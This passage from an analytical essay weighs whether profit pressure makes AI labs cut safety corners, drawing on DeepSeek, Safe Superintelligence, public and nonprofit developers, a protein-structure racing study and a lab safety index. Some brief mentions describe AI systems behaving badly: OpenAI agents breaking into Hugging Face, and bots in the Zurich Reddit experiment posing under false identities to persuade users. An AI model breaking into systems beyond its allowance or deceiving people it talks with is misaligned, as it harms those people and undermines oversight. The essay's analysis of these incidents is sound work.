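There is even less evidence about safety. DeepSeek has never disclosed how long it tests a model, so outsiders can't tell whether it has shortened its testing since June. ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting, although Liang told the investors that he wanted DeepSeek's models to help build their own successors. Investors who did not ask about safety before investing seem unlikely to insist on it afterwards.

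Open release will be the easiest promise to check. Liang said he would probably keep publishing even his strongest models, and argued that DeepSeek's low costs let it earn a good profit while others ran the same models. If DeepSeek held back a flagship model, that would be a clear change, but the reason could be that investors wanted exclusive products, that the Chinese government objected to giving away a strategic technology, or that the model was too dangerous to publish.

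The investors' influence may not show for years, since the June group cannot sell before 2031. A listing would bring in new shareholders sooner. It would also require a prospectus with several years of accounts, which should show how much of its founder's money DeepSeek spent and how much it earned during the period when it said it wasn't trying to make money.

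## Safe Superintelligence and other labs funded before they have a product

Safe Superintelligence has had outside investors since its first months and has never sold anything. Its pressure for profit comes mainly from those investors, so it helps separate the influence of investors from that of a lab's need for revenue. DeepSeek before 2026 was a poor test of investor influence because its only investor was its founder. If Safe Superintelligence hurries, it can't be because it needs sales to pay its bills, while a slow pace would show that investors who hope for a fortune don't always make a lab hurry.

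### A share of a very large profit

Investors in such a lab pay for years of research in return for shares. They earn nothing in the meantime and may lose everything if the research fails. The lab has no revenue pressure while the money lasts, but its owners want a profit as much as other shareholders.

A lab with no sales to lose might still have a financial reason to hurry. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025. Suppose one of them thinks it has a 5 percent chance of being the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and will otherwise be worthless. Success would then have to make the lab worth $640 billion for the investor to break even on average. If three more months of safety testing cut the chance of winning to 4 percent, the shares would be worth a fifth less to that investor.

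The incentive to hurry is much weaker if several labs can share the market, because a lab that comes second then loses less. It is also weaker if a careless release could ruin the company, since testing then protects the investment.

### The founding promise

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, the company promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and wrote that its business model left safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". This covers only short-term pressure, so investors could still expect a large return later.

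GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quoted Sutskever as saying he meant safe in the sense of nuclear safety, not content moderation. He said the lab would sell no products before reaching superintelligence, and that this would keep it "fully insulated" from a "competitive rat race".

But in the same statement the lab wrote that it would make its AI more capable "as fast as possible", as long as its safety work stayed ahead. A lab with patient investors and no customers could have chosen a slower pace. The safety condition might slow it down in practice, but the lab didn't explain in the statement how it would measure whether safety was ahead, or who would decide.

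Fortune (2024) noted at Safe Superintelligence's launch that it was unclear how the company would pay its bills and earn its investors a return, and whether it would cap their profits, as OpenAI then did.

### Three rounds and an offer from Meta

Investors put about $8 billion into Safe Superintelligence in three rounds before it had a product, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). The company has roughly 50 employees, so it raised about $160 million per employee.

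| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead or sole investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Not reported |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks |
| July 2026 | $5 billion (reported) | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

Safe Superintelligence's valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, though the company had no product or stated business model. The Decoder relayed a *Financial Times* report that even investors had seen little of the research. They were betting mainly on Sutskever's record and the size of the potential return.

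Two of the investors were also AI chip suppliers. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Nvidia had both bought stakes in SSI, in the same week that Alphabet's cloud business announced a deal to sell SSI access to its AI chips.

Meta then tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, but Gross, the chief executive, left in mid-2025 for Meta's new superintelligence lab. Sutskever, who replaced him, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Gross had "in some sense said yes" to Meta and had gained a lot of cash by doing so. He said nobody else from the company had joined Meta.

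This is only Sutskever's account. If he is right about the money, a wealthier rival can hire away a lab's chief executive even when the lab's own investors are patient. His refusal to sell is decent evidence that he wasn't after the quickest profit, though he may have expected a much larger one later.

### Sutskever's doubts about the plan

By that interview, on 25 November 2025, Sutskever was less sure of the founding plan. When Patel asked whether the lab still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He still saw a lot of merit in staying out of day-to-day competition, saying that companies in the market had to join a "rat race" that forced difficult trade-offs on them.

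That supports the own-revenue version, and he had worked inside a commercial lab. But he was also explaining why investors should prefer his company's design, so he had an interest in making the alternative sound bad.

Sutskever gave two reasons why the lab might release something earlier. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He also thought the public and governments needed to see powerful AI, because even most people who work on AI find it hard to imagine future systems. He said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and that this might affect the company's plans.

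Patel also argued that airplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, found failures and fixed them, and he saw no reason why superintelligence would be different. If he is right, a lab without customers gives up some of the information it needs to make its system safe. Sutskever replied that even a lab going straight to superintelligence would release it gradually, and that the question was what to release first. He imagined a system that keeps learning on the job, like a very bright teenager starting work.

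In 2024, Sutskever ruled out releasing any product before superintelligence. In 2025, he said the lab might release one earlier and would introduce superintelligence itself in steps. He did not mention pressure from investors, and when Patel asked how the lab would make money, he said the answer would "reveal itself".

He also expected several labs to build such systems at roughly the same time, compete on price and then specialize in different kinds of work. An investor who believed this would worry less about coming second and so have less reason to hurry. Patel was doubtful, because a system that can learn any job might let the first company to build one take over every kind of work.

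### Nvidia's $5 billion

On 27 July 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced a "substantial investment" in the lab and access to its newest chips, the Vera Rubin platform. Neither company disclosed the amount, but Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters reported that a person briefed on the deal put it at $5 billion, which would be more than the lab had raised in its first two years. Sources also told Reuters that the deal had come together within weeks.

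Safe Superintelligence announced that it would "10x our compute in the next 12 months", saying its research was now worth scaling (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

Eight months earlier, Sutskever had told Patel that the lab had enough compute to prove its ideas. He argued that bigger labs spend much of the money they raise on running models for customers, and much of their staff's time on sales and product features. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Sutskever thought such labs divided their compute among too many projects. But he accepted that much more compute would help anyone who wanted to build the very best system, so the Nvidia deal is consistent with what he said then. With that deal, his lab took a lot of outside money to pay for bigger machines,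 as OpenAI and DeepSeek had done before it.

A tenfold increase in a year doesn't prove that the lab is racing, because Sutskever might want the same computer if he had no rivals. The joint press release described the goal as "robustly aligned" AI but mentioned no safety test that the lab had to pass before scaling up.

Nvidia's motives differ from those of an ordinary investor. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) described Nvidia as using its profits to support its own customers. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) said Safe Superintelligence would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* noted that the lab had mainly used Google's chips until then, so the deal also helped Nvidia compete with Google.

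The investor version of the profit explanation usually assumes that investors want a product because they will be paid from its sales. Nvidia, as an investor, can earn money as soon as the lab buys chips, even if the lab never releases a model. Such an investor has less reason to press for an early launch and more reason to want large training runs. The lab's compute would then grow without hurried releases, which fits its record so far.

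### The August rumor

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in Safe Superintelligence, said on a podcast that the lab would launch a model that month. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported on 26 August that the launch could come by early the following week. It also reported an unattributed estimate that some of the lab's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

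FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, found that as of 14 November the lab had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months since it was founded. The lab had posted nothing new on its updates page since the Nvidia announcement. FutureSearch estimated an 8 percent chance that the lab would release or announce anything in 2026, down from 38 percent in August, and a 42 percent chance that it would still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

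If Globes was right about the pressure, investors wanted a product sooner than the founding plan allowed, as we would expect from the investor version. But they hadn't gotten one by mid-November. Sutskever may have enough control to refuse them, or he may have had nothing ready to show.

Sutskever took a softer line on early releases in his interview with Patel, eight months before Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence. FutureSearch's timeline wrongly places the interview in July 2026, alongside the investment, which makes it look as if Nvidia's money influenced him. In the July press release, the lab still described itself as a "straight-shot" lab with one product, so its official plan had not changed.

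### Anthropic and Thinking Machines

Anthropic now has many customers, but it too began with investors and no product. It raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and later said it had decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic could perhaps have launched a popular chatbot before OpenAI did.

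Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. It explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so a release would do less to speed up the field. Later that year, Amazon and Google agreed to invest up to $6 billion between them. Anthropic therefore changed course after a rival's release but before its largest investments.

This fits the market-wide version of the profit explanation better than the investor version, because Anthropic already had investors when it held Claude back. But Jaan Tallinn, who led the 2021 round, has long funded work on the dangers of AI and was probably more willing to wait than a typical fund.

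Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in early 2025, raised about $2 billion that summer at a valuation of $12 billion. It had no product yet but intended to sell one soon, and in October 2025 it launched Tinker, a service for customizing open-weight models. Nvidia later invested in the lab, and the two companies agreed to deploy enough Vera Rubin computing systems to use at least one gigawatt of electricity.

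Thinking Machines had planned on products from the start, so there is little sign that money or rivals made it change course. It is more useful as a comparison with Safe Superintelligence. Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia invested in both, but Thinking Machines had a product on sale within months, while Safe Superintelligence has shown nothing in more than two years. The founders' plans seem to explain this difference better than the kind of investor does.

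### What silence can prove

Safe Superintelligence has not released anything or made a specific promise about testing, so it cannot have rushed a release or broken such a promise. Its clean record on several of the usual measures of corner-cutting is therefore not evidence that the lab is careful.

At least three explanations fit the lab's silence. It may be holding back a strong model out of caution. It may be racing in private towards a superintelligence that it plans to release only when finished. Or its research may not have produced anything worth showing. We would expect no releases by late 2026 under all three, so the lack of releases gives us almost no reason to prefer one. The Nvidia deal counts a little against the last explanation, because Nvidia invested after what it called "rare access" to the research, although it also wanted the lab as a customer.

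The silence shows that a lab can take billions of dollars from investors and go more than two years without a product. This is evidence against a strong form of the investor version, in which investors soon force every lab to release a product, but not against a weaker form, in which they make a lab work faster in private.

Safe Superintelligence could have a serious accident even without a product. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on an unreleased research prototype. A tenfold increase in compute would probably make Safe Superintelligence's models more capable of causing a similar accident. The lab doesn't seem to have published a safety framework, so outsiders can't check its precautions.

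Keeping a model secret has some safety benefits, because rivals can't speed up in response to a model they haven't heard of. DeepSeek's R1, which was public, made several rivals hurry. Sutskever told Patel that when a lab releases a new kind of system, competitors learn that something different is possible, even if they can't tell how it works.

But he also came close to giving competition as a reason for secrecy. When Patel asked how AI might learn as efficiently as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". If he was protecting a lead, then his lab was already behaving like a competitor, even though it has nothing to sell. The secrecy looks like an effect of the commercial market, though a lab that wanted to be first for any other reason would guard its ideas too.

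His calm tone in public is weak evidence about the lab's pace. OpenAI's founders also sounded relaxed in their 2015 announcement but not in their private emails, which came out only because of Musk's lawsuit. Anthropic, by contrast, had decided to hold back a model when it was silent in 2022, but outsiders learned this only when the company chose to tell them.

Legally required disclosures are unlikely to settle soon whether profit drives the AI race. California's AI safety law requires developers to publish a safety framework only if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train very large models. Safe Superintelligence could train a model as large as any of OpenAI's and still be exempt because it sells nothing.

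## Universities, nonprofits and public institutes

Some AI developers have no investors. Charities, universities and governments support them with grants, donated machines or time on public supercomputers, and few of these funders hope to earn anything from the models. If profit drives the AI race, these developers should be the most careful.

Models from universities, nonprofits and public institutes are well behind the frontier, so these institutions' restraint is weak evidence that profit drives the AI race. Their failures are more informative, because the need for sales can't be the reason a charity or a university cuts corners.

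### Grants, donated machines and public supercomputers

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in 2014. The institute makes a family of language models called OLMo. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million, about half from each. Nvidia may gain a customer for its chips, as it did with Safe Superintelligence.

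Other projects rely on public machines. BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, trained its model BLOOM for three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French government paid for, according to *BLOOM* (2022). The AI company Hugging Face organized much of the work. Switzerland's Apertus had less help from industry. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team from EPFL and ETH Zurich, the country's two federal institutes of technology, and advisers who include staff of the Swiss national supercomputing center.

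| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters of the largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion |
| OLMo 2 | Allen Institute for AI | November 2024 to March 2025 | 32 billion |
| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing center | September 2025 | 70 billion |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | November 2025 | 32 billion |

### The distance from the frontier

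Apertus, a public project, was further behind frontier models in training compute in 2025 than BLOOM had been in 2022. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. BigScience trained BLOOM on about 366 billion tokens, which works out to 3.9 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier. The Swiss team trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of what the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training three years before.

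The gap was even wider in 2026. In the spring, DeepSeek's founder guessed that the largest American model used about 800 billion parameters at each step, which would be 11 times as many as Apertus and 25 times as many as the largest Olmo. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round, more than 400 times the grant to the Allen Institute.

Better methods make up for some of this. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (OLMo Team, 2025) found the OLMo 2 models competitive with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini. But those were two of OpenAI's cheaper models, and OpenAI's best were already well ahead.

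### What they publish and what they test

Companies rarely disclose what they trained a model on, partly because a list of sources would help rivals and anyone planning to sue. The Allen Institute, by contrast, released the full training data for OLMo 2, along with the code, the logs and thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar release covering every stage of the newer models. Outsiders can use these materials to check whether a model worked out an answer or had seen it in training, which is nearly impossible with a commercial model.

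The Swiss team put unusual effort into complying with the law. It called its models "compliant" in the subtitle of its report, and two of the project's advisers came from Vischer, a law firm. The team excluded from its training data any text from websites whose owners had opted out of crawling by AI companies, even if the text was collected before they opted out. It also changed the training method to make Apertus less likely to repeat its sources word for word.

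These developers have done less than the frontier labs about dangerous abilities. Like DeepSeek's, their published safety tests mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it produces toxic or biased text. They have published little on how much a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

These models are weak, which excuses some of this. European law presumes that a model poses systemic risks, and so requires more testing, once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Apertus falls just below that threshold. The excuse will become less convincing if public models improve, because anyone can download their weights.

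In August 2025 the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute reported on models they had trained after filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. The experiment required control over the training data, so a lab that had only someone else's finished model could not have run it.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

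LAION is a German nonprofit that publishes data for training image models. Its largest dataset, LAION-5B, came out in 2022 and contained links to 5.8 billion images on the web, with their captions. Stability AI, a London start-up, helped shape the dataset, and developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. He worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. His main tools compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, so the researchers did not have to view the images themselves. He found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child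 Sexual Abuse*.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings only that day, from a journalist, and could have removed the links sooner with earlier notice. After the withdrawal, it compared its data with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection groups in Britain and Canada, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed, and released a cleaned dataset in August 2024. LAION considers 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead by then.

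LAION had filtered the data before the first release but left out a precaution that already existed. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommended checking new datasets against lists of known abuse images or working with a child-protection group, and LAION later did both. It also had reason to doubt its filters. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) quoted an earlier reply on the chat service Discord that there was "no guarantee" all illegal material was gone.

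Thiel told Fortune (2023) that AI enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures seemed to have built the dataset, and that people don't necessarily think about child safety when they start a project. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that he also blamed competition, which had led developers to rush generative AI to market. Competition explains Stability AI's behavior better than that of LAION, which had nothing to bring to market. But LAION was also reacting to the companies. Its founder, Christoph Schuhmann, said he wanted the dataset to be public partly to keep a few powerful firms from controlling AI.

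Google handled similar material more carefully. In 2022 it decided not to release its image model Imagen, which it had trained on a LAION dataset, after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data. Google had a reputation to protect and could afford the audit, while LAION described itself as a nonprofit with limited resources. Commercial interests probably made Google act more safely in this case, but other companies released models trained on the same kind of data.

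### Pirated books in the Pile

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord who wanted an open alternative to GPT-3. They had no product and used computers lent by companies and by Google's research program. At the end of that year they published the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text for training language models. One part, Books3, contained the text of about 197,000 books. The programmer Shawn Presser had taken them from a copy of Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated e-books.

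EleutherAI disclosed this, naming Bibliotik in its paper on the Pile. Presser later explained that he wanted independent developers to have the kind of data that OpenAI had. Like Schuhmann, he was trying to keep up with companies, although neither man needed to sell anything. This gives some support to the market-wide version of the profit explanation, but the support would be stronger if either man had faced a deadline.

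In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner identified many of the books in Books3 in an article for *The Atlantic*, and a Danish anti-piracy group got the dataset's main host to take it down. By then Meta and Bloomberg had trained models on it. A federal judge wrote in 2025 that one of Anthropic's founders had also downloaded Books3 in early 2021, knowing that it came from unauthorized copies. The judge held that training on books could be fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books from two other pirate libraries.

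So volunteers and a well-funded company took the same shortcut within months of each other. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released a replacement for the Pile, with eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. It came more than four years after the original, but it corrects the problem more thoroughly than most companies have.

### The Zurich experiment

Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI bots to join in. The bots posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and the most successful version, which tailored its arguments to each user, changed people's minds 18 percent of the time. According to a draft of the results described by iAfrica, the bots were three to six times as persuasive as human commenters.

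The bots posed as a Black man and as a survivor of sexual assault, a moderator told Retraction Watch in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers also falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent. Willison noted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers read the comments before posting them, which means that people approved the false identities.

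The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. But its advice was not binding, a spokesperson told 404 Media. The moderators complained that the researchers later changed their methods without going back to the committee. In an email quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the study was important enough to conduct "even if it meant disobeying the rules". Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the committee issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

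This was a serious breach of research ethics, but haste doesn't explain it well. Asking users for consent would have revealed that they might be arguing with a machine and spoiled the experiment. The researchers seem to have skipped consent because they believed the results were very important. Frontier labs justify some of the risks they take in a similar way.

OpenAI had studied persuasion on the same forum more carefully. The moderators pointed out that it used a downloaded copy of the discussions and did not experiment on people without their consent. OpenAI also had an agreement with Reddit to use its content, so it had a business relationship to lose. OpenAI's method could not show how people behave when they don't know they are in a study, which the Zurich team wanted to find out.

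Scandals like these are a poor guide to how often nonprofits and universities cut corners. Thiel could search LAION-5B because LAION had published it, and reporters could trace Books3 because EleutherAI had named its source. Companies that keep their training data secret may have the same problems without anyone finding out.

### Larger samples from outside AI

Regulators keep much better counts of broken rules in older industries than in AI. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared publicly and privately owned facilities under two American environmental laws, using records for about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011 and about 4,300 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Public plants and hospitals were about 9 percent more likely than similar private ones to break the clean air rules and 20 percent more likely to be serious violators.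 Public utilities had 14 percent more health violations and 29 percent more violations of the rules on testing and reporting. Most of these gaps are small in absolute terms. Only about 5 percent of the plants and hospitals were serious violators in a given year, so 20 percent more means about one extra facility in a hundred. The difference in clean air violations was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers included every type of facility. They argue that public managers find it harder to raise money for compliance and have less to fear from penalties. Regulators were about 20 percent less likely to fine public plants and hospitals for violations. Neither explanation involves a race. Having less to fear from penalties might apply to a state-funded AI lab, but difficulty raising money applies only to a lab that is short of it.

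The closest statistical evidence on racing comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether scientists do worse work when they fear that someone else will publish first. Most of the scientists worked at universities and competed for credit rather than customers.

Researchers usually determine a protein's structure by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. They then deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records the dates and uses the same method to score every model. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 proteins, using only the first structure deposited for each, and measured four things.

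- **Potential** is how much attention a protein's structure was likely to attract. Hill and Stein predicted how the paper would rank in citations over its first three years, using only facts known in advance, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein.
- **Competition** is whether a second team had already deposited the same or a very similar protein when the first team's structure became public.
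- **Speed** is the time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure. It leaves out the growing of the crystal, which can take longest.
- **Quality** combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, the fit between the model and data held back for checking, and the share of implausible angles in the protein chain. The archive calculates or verifies all three, so authors can't flatter their own work.

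Hill and Stein compared high-potential proteins (the 90th percentile) with low-potential ones (the 10th). The high-potential proteins were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race, although only about one in ten was. Scientists finished work on them about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large gap. Quality was also lower when Hill and Stein compared different projects by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing high-potential proteins can't fully explain the gap.

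### The structural genomics groups

Important proteins may simply be harder to work on, which could also explain the results. Hill and Stein's results barely changed when they adjusted for the size of each molecule, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. They therefore needed a comparison group of scientists who worked on similar proteins but had less to gain from being first.

Structural genomics groups faced little pressure to compete for publication. Governments funded these large consortia to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and only 19 percent of the structures they deposited appeared in a publication, compared with 83 percent for everyone else. If important proteins are harder to map, they should be harder for these groups too. Any loss of quality at ordinary labs beyond that is probably due to competition.

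The table shows how the work changed between low-potential and high-potential proteins. I calculated the figures from Hill and Stein's estimates.

| | Structural genomics groups | Other labs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 1.8 months longer | 2.5 months shorter | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.26 lower | 0.65 lower | 0.39 |

The structural genomics groups spent more time on important proteins than on less important ones, while other labs spent less. Quality was lower for important proteins at both kinds of lab, but the drop was more than twice as large at the other labs. Hill and Stein consider the difference between the two drops, about 0.4, a conservative estimate of the effect of competition, because the structural genomics groups may also have cared a little about being first. For the least important proteins, the two kinds of lab did work of about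 the same quality.

The structural genomics groups were also more than a year faster on average, mainly because they didn't stop to write papers. Judging by speed alone would therefore wrongly identify them as the labs that were racing.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. The first group planned to finish in 11 months, and the second in 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six precautions such as repeating the main experiments. Researchers in most of the other sciences surveyed responded similarly, though fewer than one in ten of those contacted completed the survey.

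### How far this carries over to AI

The study is strong evidence that people will rush and do worse work even when they have nothing to sell. The version of the profit explanation based on a lab's own revenue can't account for that. Public money paid for many of the labs that rushed as well as for the structural genomics groups, so the difference was how much their scientists gained from being first. If AI is similar, removing the need for sales won't slow a lab down much while its researchers still want to win. OpenAI's years as a charity fit this pattern.

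The Allen Institute and the Swiss team look more like the structural genomics groups. They build models for others to study and can't hope to beat the frontier labs. But Ettinger and colleagues present their flagship as the strongest "fully-open" reasoning model released so far, so there is some competition for the lead among open projects too.

The rewards for winning a race are much larger in AI than in biology. In Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), biologists who lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all, although their work received less attention. If a penalty that mild can affect the quality of research, the prospect of building superintelligence first could presumably affect it more. But in Hill and Stein's theory, teams can't see each other's progress. AI labs can at least see the models their rivals release, so a lab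 with a clear lead might realize that it has time to be careful.

The survey did not cover computer science, and the quality of a protein model is not the same as safety. A biologist who rushes gets a worse model of the protein she set out to study, and the archive gives it a poor public score. An AI lab can skip a safety test and still release an excellent product, which probably makes safety more tempting to neglect. But in the survey, expected speed changed about ten times as much as planned precautions, so a lab could also save a lot of time without giving up many of its tests.

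Rushed protein research is also easier to repair than the release of an open-weight model. Later teams recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, usually by repeating the whole experiment at around $120,000 per protein. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971. Money can't undo a model's release in the same way. LAION cleaned its dataset, but people still have the early version of Stable Diffusion on their own computers, and Thiel found that this version was the most popular model for making explicit images.

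## Safety records compared across labs

Nobody can score every AI lab by the same method, the way Hill and Stein could score protein models. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index comes closest, because its reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to the same date. DeepSeek, the only one of the nine insulated from revenue pressure, ranked eighth.

DeepSeek's ranking seems to be weak evidence against the idea that a lab's own need for revenue makes it careless. If that idea were right, DeepSeek should have come near the top, and it did not. But it is only one of nine labs, and it lost marks partly because it publishes so little about its safety work.

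### How the reviewers graded

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They used model cards, research papers, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey emailed to the companies in April. They stopped collecting on 3 June 2026, when DeepSeek had not yet closed its first outside funding round, so the evidence on DeepSeek comes from a period when its founder was still funding it.

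Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then gave letter grades, worth from 4.3 points for an A+ to 0 for an F. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores. Information sharing has ten indicators and governance has four, so a typical governance indicator counts for more than twice as much as a typical information sharing indicator.

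| Company | Score | Answered the survey | Weights of its flagship model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Closed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Closed |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Closed |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | Open |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | No | Closed |
| xAI | 0.65 | No | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | Open |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | Open |

The numerical scores are more reliable than the letter grades, because the institute's report gives OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another.

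### One low score among nine

The other eight companies average 1.375, about 0.9 more than DeepSeek. That is a large gap on this scale, but it comes from a single insulated lab. If funding made no difference and every order of the nine companies were equally likely, DeepSeek would come eighth or ninth about 22 percent of the time, and last about 11 percent of the time. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce no more than 5 percent of the time, and one lab can't meet that standard in a table of fewer than 20 companies.

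If DeepSeek had ranked first, that would also have been weak evidence, because it would have happened by luck 1 time in 9.

DeepSeek's low ranking is still weak evidence against the theory. Suppose the own-revenue version is right, and an insulated lab is therefore half as likely as others to finish in the bottom two. DeepSeek's result would then have a 1 in 9 chance, compared with 2 in 9 if funding doesn't matter. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities were equally likely should now give the theory about a one in three chance.

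Adding xAI makes the pattern look stronger. It ranked seventh, and its sales never came close to covering its costs. If xAI counts as a second insulated lab, the chance that both would land in the bottom three by luck is 1 in 12. But xAI may not qualify, because by June 2026 it had lenders and outside shareholders and was owned by a rocket company. Deciding to include it only after seeing the scores would also bias the result.

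### Why DeepSeek's score may be too low

The institute acknowledges that secretive labs can look worse on the index than they are, and the survey results suggest the effect is large. All five companies that answered the survey scored higher than all four that didn't, with averages of 1.83 and 0.58. If answering were unrelated to the scores, a split this complete would occur only 1 time in 126. Answering was itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave reviewers evidence on several others. Careful companies may also be more willing to answer, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But DeepSeek's 0.47 is not unusual among the four that didn't answer, since the other three average 0.62.

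The three companies with open-weight flagships also did badly, averaging 0.56 against 1.63 for the other six. Mistral complained that the method penalizes open models and argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as rewards for outsiders who find security flaws, which suit a company that runs its own model. But it is a poor objection to the indicator on whether users can strip out a model's protections, because users of open-weight models can do this and the reviewers had good reason to care about it.

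American companies often publish voluntary safety promises, while Chinese companies tend to follow official standards, including draft rules. The institute's staff therefore gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese law, and wrote that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because of what regulators expect of them. The three Chinese companies scored 0.74 on average and the six Western ones 1.54, although xAI and Mistral scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba.

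DeepSeek's models were also weaker than the leaders'. When the institute chose its companies in April, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the public leaderboard the institute consulted. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index for one more edition because the company was still investing in research. A lab with weaker models has less need for the most demanding tests.

Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This probably made the grades harsher for every company. It would affect the ranking only if some companies address these concerns better than others, and Anthropic may well do so.

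The index is also slightly circular as a test of the profit explanation, because one of its 37 indicators gives credit for legal structures that put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic does well on it because five trustees with no financial stake in the company can choose a growing share of its board. DeepSeek's entry reads only "For-profit company", the same as Alibaba's and Z.ai's, although DeepSeek's owner did not need it to sell anything. This indicator can't have moved the scores far, but the reviewers did not consider the difference in funding that matters most here.

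### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

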